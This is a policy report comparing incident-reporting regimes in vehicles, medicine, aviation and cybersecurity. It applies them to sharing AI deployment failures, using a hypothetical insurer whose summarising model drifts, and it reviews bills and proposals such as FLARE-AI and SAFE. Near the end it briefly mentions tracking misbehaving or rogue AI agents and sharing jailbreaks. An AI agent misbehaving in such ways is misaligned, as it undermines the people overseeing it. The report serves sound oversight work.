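In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered both manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes involving them. A company had to report a serious crash within one day (later five) if the automated system had been running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It didn't have to decide first whether the software was at fault. This trigger is much simpler than the AI Act's causal link or California's list of conditions. The agency publishes data from the reports, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential details.

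Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, was penalized after it reported only part of a crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million and to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge that it had submitted a false report. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500.

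These penalties come to about $2.1 million, less than 0.5% of the $478 million adjustment that General Motors reported after Cruise suspended operations. California had withdrawn Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed the company had not shown them the full video. The power to stop a company from operating is a far stronger threat than a fine of this size. Financial regulators have similar power over insurers, which need a licence to sell policies.

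Cruise developed its own software, so hospitals are a closer match for a deployer that buys a model. Under American rules, a hospital that learns that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer must then make its own report to the FDA. A hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although a manufacturer must if the malfunction could cause death or serious injury if it recurred.

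This arrangement addresses several of the reasons deployers keep quiet. The report reaches the one company that can fix the device. Plaintiffs generally can't use a hospital's report in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew it was false. The FDA publishes device reports but usually may not reveal which hospital sent one, which limits the damage to the hospital's reputation.

Even so, hospitals have often failed to report. In 1986, government auditors found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress extended the duty to report to hospitals in 1990, but when the FDA inspected 17 hospitals 25 years later, it found that some had not filed required reports on deaths and serious injuries. The rules also cover few of the AI tools that hospitals now use. Software that only drafts notes or summarises records often doesn't count as a medical device, so a hospital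 might have no duty to report an AI summary that left out an allergy, even if a patient died.

Both systems also depend on events that somebody can see at a particular time and place, such as a crash or an injury in an operating theatre. A rise in an insurer's error rate from 2% to 3% doesn't happen at a time and place where somebody could see it.

### The insurer under each rule

The hypothetical insurer's failure would trigger almost none of these duties, for different reasons.

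| Rule | Who must report | The insurer's missing exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not covered: the high-risk list doesn't include home-insurance claims |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not covered, for the same reason |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Possibly covered |
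| SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law | Frontier developers | Not covered: the insurer develops no models |
| SEC cyber rule | Listed companies | Not covered: no cyber-attack, and an immaterial loss |
| State data-breach laws | Holders of personal data | Not covered: nobody gained access to the data |
| H.R. 9477, if it passes | Designated developers | Not covered: a weak summary is not on the list |
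| Crash reporting | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Not covered |
| Device reporting | Hospitals, manufacturers and importers | Not covered |

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. If an insurer's model started to overcharge people of one ethnic group for health cover, the failure could well be a serious incident. The provider might have less to report if it was a financial firm with equivalent duties under another EU law, because Article 73 would then require it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing cites DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, as one such law.

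If the insurer were European, DORA would also be the rule most likely to make it report the missing exclusions. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents to their regulator, with a first notice due within 24 hours of discovery. An incident can be major if it affects a critical service, lasts more than 24 hours and costs the firm more than €100,000. The insurer's problem lasted six weeks and cost it about $120,000, which is close to the €100,000 threshold. But DORA is meant for events that compromise the security of a firm's computer systems or data, and a model that has become slightly worse at summarising doesn't obviously do that, so the insurer's lawyer would probably advise that it had nothing to report.

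Under DORA, the $120,000 counts because it is the insurer's own loss. The amount the family stood to lose doesn't affect this analysis. The $120,000 would count even if the insurer later recovered every payment from its customers, because DORA's detailed rules require firms to measure their losses before any recoveries.

### The case for high thresholds

Legislators had reasons to leave out failures like this one. The European Commission defends its narrow reading of "serious incident" by saying that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that required no action. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services likewise told Mission Local that the state doesn't mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

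The volume could be overwhelming. At an error rate of 3%, the insurer produces 30 faulty summaries a week. If 20 deployers of the model produced as many and reported each one, an authority would receive 31,200 reports a year about a single flaw. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 10,400 hours, or about six full-time staff. Deployers would also have to pay people to write the reports.

This is a good argument against reporting every wrong output, but a law could require each deployer to file one report per pattern of wrong outputs. The 20 deployers would then send 20 reports, each listing the model, the symptom and the date the symptom started.

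Deployers will often report changes that aren't real, which is a harder problem. Suppose 10,000 deployers each compare six weeks of summaries with the previous six, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even if no model had changed, about 500 would report a problem. An authority that investigated each report separately would waste most of its time.

The authority could do much better by counting reports about the same model. Suppose these deployers use 500 models, with 20 deployers for each. If false alarms are independent, the chance that five or more deployers of one model report in the same round is about 0.26%. If the authority ignored smaller groups, it would have only one or two false clusters to investigate instead of 500 false reports.

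The same filter would miss many real problems. With 100 checks a week, each deployer has about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, so the chance that five or more of the 20 would report it is only about 37%. The filter would catch larger increases much more reliably. It would still be better than a threshold of 50 deaths, which a gradual loss of accuracy in claims summaries will never reach.

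Defining a threshold can also take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that officials still haven't settled which incidents the law covers. Cyber-attacks are much more familiar than drift, so a legal definition of reportable drift could easily take longer.

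Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting threshold to the work each report takes. A law could require a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed report only for the most serious. Companies could send routine cases in periodic batches, and could also combine them and remove identifying details. For the insurer, that might mean one line in a quarterly return to its regulator.

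Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, if it has to report only what they find and no law sets a minimum standard for them. A duty to report drift would give the insurer the same reason to stop checking its summaries. To prevent that, the law would also have to require some checking, which even the AI Act doesn't do for home-insurance claims.

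## Protected reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Some industries try to get failures reported without discouraging anyone from looking for them. They make reporting voluntary and limit how anyone can use a report against whoever filed it. Three American schemes do this in different ways.

| | Aviation | Medicine | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Individuals, mostly airline crews | Hospitals and other care providers | Companies and public bodies |
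| **Who receives the report** | NASA, the space agency | A Patient Safety Organization | A sharing centre, other companies or the government |
| **What the scheme removes** | Anything that could identify a person | Names, before data go beyond the organisation | Personal data, and often the company's name |
| **What protection it gives** | No fine or licence suspension for most accidental violations | Legal privilege for reports and analyses | Immunity from lawsuits over the act of sharing |
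| **What comes back** | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Comparisons and advice | Warnings about attacks |

### Aviation and the NASA form

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. The plane descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators then discovered that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

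The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, decided to collect such reports. It asked NASA to run the system because it realised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot who has flown below her assigned altitude fills out a form describing what happened, which takes about half an hour. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. They combine it with any other reports of the same event and may phone her for details. They then remove everything that could identify her and send back the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped with the date. NASA keeps no copy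 of the strip and destroys the original report.

The strip is valuable to the pilot because it proves that she reported. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years
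- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it

Under this promise, the FAA gives up only the penalty. If it learns about the event from another source, it can still investigate and formally find that she broke a rule. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. The scheme therefore keeps near misses confidential, while accidents go to investigators who publish what they find.

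People use the system heavily. NASA received 90,100 reports in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023. According to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), it received 11,992 in June 2026, bringing the total since 1976 to well over 2.3 million. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing about the paperwork involved, puts the cost to the government at about $3 million a year and the expected volume at 126,000 reports a year, which works out to roughly $24 per report.

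According to the same filing, airlines forward 107,100 of those 126,000 reports, or 85%, to NASA from their own internal reporting programmes, so most do not come from pilots writing privately to the agency. Most of those programmes rest on agreements between the airline, the FAA and often a union, under which the FAA also limits penalties. Employers can therefore collect most of the reports, provided that employees who report are protected from the regulator's penalties.

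### What aviation gets back

NASA issued 35 safety alerts in June 2026, about one for every 340 reports it received that month. An alert goes to whoever can fix the problem. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge. Analysts also put selected reports into a public database, and a monthly newsletter reprints some of them in the reporters' own words. NASA says its reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit activity at critical moments of a flight.

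Nobody has measured how many accidents these changes prevented, and NASA concedes that the number is unknowable. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, such as better engines and collision warnings. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the reports either, because NASA doesn't verify them and people choose whether to file. If reports about an airport double, the airport might be twice as dangerous, or the pilots' union might have reminded its members to file.

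NASA also cannot make anyone act on a report. In its August 2026 newsletter, a controller describes a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its way to land at Teterboro, New Jersey. The controller begs someone to review the approach and writes that "controllers have been screaming about this for years."

An industry can collect thousands of warnings about one place and still not fix the problem. In the worst recent example, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided at Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the available data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes, but the FAA had neither analysed them well enough nor acted in time. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’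 at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial planes there in just over three years. The board does not attribute these data to NASA's scheme, so the collision isn't a failure of confidential reporting as such.

### Medicine and the protected analysis

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals record what went wrong without having to give the record to a future plaintiff. These records are separate from the device reports that hospitals must send to the FDA and manufacturers.

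A hospital chooses a Patient Safety Organization from a federal list and signs a contract with it. When a nurse discovers that a patient has received ten times the right dose, she files an internal report, and colleagues investigate and write an analysis. The hospital sends the report and analysis to the organisation, which compares them with reports from its other members and returns advice. The organisation usually knows which hospital sent each report, but it can remove names before passing data to a national database.

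The Act calls the reports and analyses "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, including some criminal cases, nobody can obtain them through a subpoena or discovery, or use them as evidence in court. The government can fine anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks them. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, and a hospital can't protect that record by attaching a copy to its report. Under a similar law for AI, the family suing the insurer could still demand the claim file, the faulty summary and the logs, but not the engineer's note of 4 May if she had written it within the protected system. The insurer could still use her findings to repair its process. Such a law would weaken the third premise of McGregor's argument, that a plaintiff may obtain whatever a company writes about a failure.

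Some courts have narrowed the protection. The Florida constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use the federal Act to withhold incident reports that Florida law required them to keep. A hospital that writes one document for two purposes may therefore lose the privilege, as Capital One did when it could not separate its breach report from ordinary business.

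Participation is voluntary, and in 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Of those, 97% found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later events. These are the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to join and stay, and the survey didn't measure whether fewer patients were harmed. Many hospitals outside the program said it duplicated work they already did.

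Learning across the country has come much more slowly. The national database published its first figures only in 2019, fourteen years after the Act. Hospitals and organisations had recorded events in different formats, and some preferred their own to the government's standard one. AI incident reports have no agreed standard either, so efforts to learn from them could face a similar delay.

An earlier study by the same inspector general found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events in which care harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Reviewers identified these events by reading the records of patients who had left hospital in October 2008, then checked whether each hospital's system contained them. Staff often had not thought of the event as something to report, for example because they saw it as an expected side effect.

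Nobody has measured this for AI deployers. The result also shows the limits of legal privilege, which can protect a hospital's reports only if staff write them. An AI scribe's omission is probably even easier to overlook than a side effect.

### Cybersecurity and the sharing centres

In cybersecurity, companies mostly report to each other. *Challenges and Opportunities of Enabling Information Sharing* (2024), from INSA, a trade association for intelligence and national security, describes how this works. Companies in one industry join a non-profit sharing centre, which vets them and usually has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. A bank that spots a new kind of attack sends the technical details to its centre, labelled to show how widely they may be shared. The centre can pass them to other banks or the government without naming the bank that sent them.

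Members generally leave out how badly an attack disrupted them, how much they lost, and anything that could identify them if the warning leaked. These omissions matter little in a technical warning, because another bank can block a malicious website without knowing how much the first victim lost. They might matter more in an AI warning. An insurer deciding whether to recheck 3,800 summaries would want to know whether the last company that found exclusions missing lost $5,000 or $5 million.

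The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that take part in these exchanges. They get an antitrust exemption, protection from liability for sharing, and an exemption from public records laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). They must remove personal information before sharing. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege, and that the government has only limited power to use the information against the company in regulatory enforcement.

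These protections cover only the sharing. If a bank warns others about an attack that exposed its customers' data, the customers can't sue over the warning but can still sue over the exposure. An equivalent for AI would let the insurer tell its peers about missing exclusions without losing privilege or breaking antitrust law, but it wouldn't affect the family's claim.

The Act's lapse in 2025 was an accidental test of how much such protection matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that Congress restored it on 12 November, six weeks after it expired. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026).

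The current extension of the information sharing law still ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year renewal and the Senate version does not.

The Congressional Research Service had warned that without the Act companies might share less. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that were considering sharing for the first time. This is one person's impression, and the alliance requires its members to contribute, which gave them a reason to continue that others lacked. Companies may also have assumed that Congress would soon renew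 the law. Still, it suggests that established groups can keep sharing for some time out of habit and because of contracts, and that legal protection matters more to newcomers, as nearly all AI deployers would be.

### Readers who don't contribute

The government's own channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, relies on voluntary contributions. The Department of Homeland Security runs it under the 2015 Act to send technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, directly from one organisation's computers to another's. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the data comes from government agencies. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving the data, but only six were sending any.

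The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the volume of shared indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The number of participants fell by more than half over the same period. The channel had relied so heavily on one contributor that there was never much exchange among its participants.

This looks a lot like the open pool of 20 deployers, where each was better off reading reports than writing them. It also suggests that legal protection isn't enough, since companies had liability protection and an antitrust exemption throughout those years. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which is closer to the members-only pool, apparently kept its members sharing even when the law lapsed. But companies may have had other reasons to ignore the government's channel. Many disliked the quality of the data, and members of a sharing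 centre may have seen little point in reporting twice.

Sharing centres also need funding. TechTarget reports that the centre for American states and local governments lost $48.5 million in federal funding after 21 years. It planned to continue with paying members, but two-thirds of states and thousands of local governments were expected to lose access. Governments that can't afford the fee are probably also the least able to find threats on their own.

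### Should reports be confidential?

McGregor believes that people report failures in aviation because the system exists to prevent repeat failures, not to punish anyone, and he wants AI to adopt the same "blameless" culture. NASA makes a similar case in its filing, predicting a significant loss of safety data if reporters lose their protection. This is plausible, since a pilot who accidentally strays into restricted airspace for a minute is often the only person who could report it.

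Calling aviation's reporting system "blameless" is a slight overstatement, because the FAA can still punish people who break a rule deliberately, report late or have a recent violation on record. Filing a NASA report protects someone from punishment for an honest mistake only once every few years.

The opposing view is that exposure makes companies behave better, and the best evidence for it comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies that file with the SEC to include their mines' safety citations and deaths in their financial reports, although the same records were already public on a government website. In a 2017 study, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, Hans Christensen and three other accounting researchers tested whether displaying this information more prominently made mines safer.

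They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect = (filers after ÷ filers before) ÷ (others after ÷ others before) − 1

The researchers found that injuries fell by about 13% at the filers' mines relative to the others. For example, if injuries fell from 100 to 78 at the filers' mines and from 100 to 90 at the others, the relative change would be 0.78 ÷ 0.90 − 1, or about −13%. Mines in general were getting safer, so only the extra improvement is attributed to the rule. Safety citations fell by 11% and labour productivity by about 0.9%, which suggests that companies achieved some of the improvement by working more slowly.

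The comparison can't rule out every other cause. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010 killed 29 people, and its owner was a listed company. If inspectors and investors then put more pressure on other listed owners, the rule's estimated effect would include the effect of that pressure. Companies also report their own injuries, so part of the 13% fall in injuries could be injuries they stopped recording. The fall in citations is harder to explain by underreporting, because government inspectors issue them.

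The result doesn't transfer easily to AI, mainly because of those inspectors. They visit mines whether or not the owner wants them to, so a company can't improve its record by keeping quiet. The insurer, whose summaries nobody inspects, could keep a clean record by not checking them. The mining study also doesn't show what happens when a government publishes reports made in confidence, because the mines' records had never been secret.

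The two sides are often arguing about different events. Public exposure works well when outsiders can count the harm, but mistakes that only the people involved know about are better handled confidentially. Aviation does both, protecting reports of near misses and investigating crashes in public. The insurer could do the same. The engineer's account of a flaw that has hurt nobody would be confidential, but the insurer would have to tell any family whose claim it had wrongly approved.

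Protection is harder to justify in medicine, because the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the hospital's analysis even after a patient has died. Relatives can read the medical record but may never see the hospital's own explanation of the error. Defenders of the privilege argue that hospitals would not write these explanations without it. Evidence from cybersecurity, where lawyers routinely tell investigators not to write reports, gives this argument some support. But the argument only justifies protecting the analysis, not hiding from the family that an error occurred. A law can keep the analysis confidential and still require the hospital to disclose the error.

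Allmendinger and colleagues add that, under both approaches, disclosure leads to accountability only if whoever receives it can impose consequences. Investors could sell their shares in a dangerous mine, but NASA can only send another alert about Teterboro.

### Which conditions hold for AI deployers

The near miss before the TWA crash was worth sharing because other airlines flew the same approach. Deployers that use the same model are in a similar position when the provider changes it. The parallel is weaker when a failure comes from the insurer's own prompt or from a season of floods. A report would need to name the model's version so that readers could tell these cases apart. This is harder than naming the airport in a pilot's report, because a deployer may not know that its model has changed.

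Deployers have no obvious equivalent of NASA to report to. An insurance regulator has the same problem as the FAA, because insurers may not want to report failures to a body that can take away their licence. The model's provider could use the information best, but it sells the product and might end up in a lawsuit with the insurer. A trade association is closer to a cybersecurity sharing centre, so insurers might trust it, but policyholders might not, because insurers would control what it published.

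The largest difference is in what the individual gains by reporting. A pilot sends NASA a form partly because it may save her licence. The insurer's claims handler has no penalty to avoid, because no agency would fine her for an exclusion that a model left out, and reporting it might annoy her manager. Doctors who sign notes drafted by an AI scribe are more like pilots, since a medical board can discipline them for a false record. A promise of leniency for prompt reports might persuade some of them to describe errors that they now quietly correct.

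For employees without a licence at stake, the airlines' internal programmes may be a more useful model than the NASA form. The insurer could promise not to punish staff who report a bad summary, collect the reports itself, and forward them without names. But it would have to want the reports, and it would face the same disincentives that keep companies quiet.

Like crash and device reporting, all three schemes depend on somebody noticing the event. A confidential form could have let the handler share her discovery with other insurers that afternoon, but it would not have helped her make the discovery sooner.

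## Proposals for sharing AI failures among deployers

Members of Congress, researchers, insurers and technology companies have proposed ways to share information about AI failures more widely. Most of the proposals focus on AI developers or cyber-attacks. The home insurer could still use some of these schemes, but other deployers would often learn nothing as a result.

### A federal database of flaws

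Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June 2026. It would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the current text of the bill, would have NIST bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions, reporting formats and norms for when to publish a flaw. NIST would also create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and a university or research institution could run it. After three years, NIST would report to Congress on how the programme was working.

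The bill defines a flaw almost exactly as Longpre and colleagues do. The missing exclusions would probably count as a flaw, because a summary that leaves them out breaks an implicit policy about what a claims handler needs to see. The bill is more cautious about incidents: NIST would only convene people to consider a process for tracking them and to assess whether it would be worth the cost.

*Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, an announcement from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a programme for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The bill's text also mentions industry and public bodies as possible contributors, so an insurer or a hospital could send reports.

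A deployer that voluntarily reported a failure to NIST under H.R. 9333 would get no legal protection from the bill. A plaintiff could still demand the report through discovery and use it in court, and sharing a privileged analysis could still waive the privilege. The bill also doesn't promise to keep a reporter's name confidential, and it leaves questions about disclosure to the groups that NIST would convene. A lawyer who worried about the engineer's note of 4 May would worry just as much about a report to NIST. H.R. 9477, which would force developers to report, gives them far more protection than H.R. 9333 gives volunteers.

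*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed some of these protections earlier, for a reporting hub at NIST. Contributors would be able to choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let others see a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's, an arrangement close to the members-only pool. The proposal also included protection for employees who report against their employer's wishes.

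Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub would cost $10–25 million a year. H.R. 9333 authorises no money of its own. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) that a predecessor bill would cost $3 million over five years, about what NASA's aviation scheme costs in one year. That might pay for meetings and a basic database, but not for many analysts to phone the people who file reports and look for patterns, as NASA's do.

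The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, in a session where most of the AI bills passed unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The bill's predecessor also cleared the committee, in September 2024, but never became law. If H.R. 9333 hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

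### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that doesn't need an act of Congress. They designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting channels run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers accepted reports only about their own products, so anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to file several reports.

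They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Those who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the fault. The experts worked for AI developers, universities, security bodies, incident databases and similar groups, but none came from a hospital, bank or insurance company. The form therefore probably suits people who test models better than people who notice something odd in their daily work.

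Suppose the insurer's engineer files a report on 5 May. She first has to say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so people who answer yes to the last question get directions to the proper authorities instead. She answers no to the first question because the insurer hasn't yet asked any family for its money back. She also answers no to the other two and can skip the questions about attackers.

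Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to 30. She names the model and its version, how the insurer connects to it, and where. She writes that since mid-March the model's claim summaries have more often left out policy exclusions, and she attaches an invented claim file that reproduces the fault in some runs. She leaves out customers' names, claim numbers, the insurer's full prompt and any estimate of the losses. The software doesn't remove such details, but she can create the report on her own computer without storing a copy on a server, so the insurer's lawyer can read it before she sends it.

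Because she has named the model, the software suggests its provider as a recipient, along with suitable databases and security bodies. She can choose from dozens of organisations and send the same machine-readable report to each one she picks. The provider can then look up what it changed in March. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, might publish an entry.

Other insurers aren't among the recipients, so they would learn about the missing exclusions only if they found the database entry or the provider warned them. They could then reopen claims from mid-March onwards, check whether the summaries named every exclusion, and ask the provider for an explanation. They wouldn't learn which change to the prompt had helped or, if the engineer had chosen to stay anonymous, who had sent the report. It would be fairly easy to reach other insurers, for example through a trade association,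 because the software is open source and Longpre and colleagues designed it so that new recipients can join.

FLARE-AI is at an early stage. A demonstration is online, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a company legally required to report to them would have to file separately. It also offers no protection from lawsuits.

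### Safe harbours for early reporting

A safe harbour could give deployers some protection when they share failures. In September 2026 GovAI recommended pilots that would spare companies some consequences if they reported early and candidly. The recommendation concerns frontier developers and has not been put into practice.

How much a safe harbour would help depends on what it covers. In the narrowest version, a regulator would promise not to fine the insurer for poor claims handling if it reported the flaw within 30 days and warned the affected families. The families would lose nothing, because they could still sue. A broader version would stop plaintiffs from using the report in court, though they could prove their case with other evidence. The broadest would shield the insurer from claims about the flaw itself, leaving a family with a $20,000 bill and no remedy.

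*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US think tank IAPS, suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. This protection, similar to that for sharing information about cyber threats, would still allow lawsuits over the original failure.

The same paper proposed a deposit, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The idea would also work for deployers. In the earlier pool of 20, where a report cost its author $60,000, a member that would forfeit a $70,000 deposit by staying silent would be $10,000 better off reporting. But a deployer could avoid the deposit by not joining, so the scheme would have to share reports only with members. Somebody would also have to decide whether a vague report counted as good faith.

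There is a good case for starting with a trial, since nobody knows how much leniency a deployer needs before it will report. An insurance regulator could offer the narrow version for two years and see what reports it received. It would have to set the deadline carefully, because if the 30 days began only when a company noticed a flaw, a company that never checked its summaries would never miss the deadline. The aviation scheme deals with this by also counting the days from when the pilot should have known.

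### Claims data from liability insurers

Companies buy liability insurance to cover harm they cause, and they have to explain what happened when they make a claim. Liability insurers could therefore collect accounts of AI failures from many deployers. The home insurer in the example would be a customer of a separate liability insurer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, modeled on CyberAcuView, through which cyber insurers pool data. The database would combine public records with private information from policyholders, sorted by a standard classification. The paper also suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A requirement could counteract the habit of leaving investigations unwritten, because a company would have to write an explanation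 to get paid, even if its lawyer might otherwise advise against it. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and many of the other authors work for insurers and brokers, so they would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

Insurers have tended to keep claims data to themselves, because knowing more about losses than their rivals do lets them set better prices. Trout and colleagues call this advantage a data moat and argue that in AI it will erode quickly. They cite research in which the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks 64 times as long after two years, and a two-year-old claim would be of little use in judging the risk of insuring them. This is a reasonable argument that insurers have less to lose by sharing, but it also means that the shared data would soon be out of date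 for everyone else.

Insurers have another reason to cooperate. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments rely on three model providers, so one faulty update could produce claims from many customers in the same month. An insurer with many customers might notice the cluster before any of them did.

Trout and colleagues' most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims that insurers had already closed. The project, they write, led to better medical practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. Waiting until a claim has closed removes much of the legal risk, since the patient's case is over. But if a lawsuit over an AI failure took two years to settle, the provider might already have retired the model.

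Claims data would also miss most of what deployers know. A $20,000 dispute may be too small for a company to claim on its policy, and a near miss produces no claim. General policies that don't mention AI currently cover much AI risk, so an insurer may pay for an AI failure without recording it as one. Other insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies and will collect even less data on its failures. A deployer may fear that describing its failures will raise its premium.

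### Sharing centres and the developers' exchange

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would be closer to the sharing centres that banks use for cyber threats. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft plan from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had formed a week earlier and already had more than 120 members. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

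Companies would use a confidential channel to report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and operational near misses, and the alliance would analyse the reports. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would also have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the Linux Foundation explains the proposal by saying that companies now often investigate AI security incidents internally and that it knows of no widely adopted way to share operational failures in confidence.

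*What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), from the technology company TinyFish's newsletter, compares the draft with the aviation scheme. SAFE lists nine kinds of evidence that members must keep after a reportable event, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. But reports would go directly to the alliance rather than through an independent body like NASA. The draft mentions removing identities only as a principle, and it offers no safe harbour to companies that report. TinyFish doubts that companies will have enough reason to use it.

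The home insurer would have an extra reason to hesitate, because some of the alliance's members may be its own suppliers. It is also unclear whether SAFE would accept the insurer's report. The missing exclusions involve no attack, and a model that only writes summaries is not really an agent. They might count as an operational near miss, depending on how the final guidelines define one. In August the plan was still a draft open for comments.

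AI developers already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part so far. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, they share jailbreaks and other exploitable flaws, threats against the models, and signs that a model could help cause large-scale harm, such as with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes.

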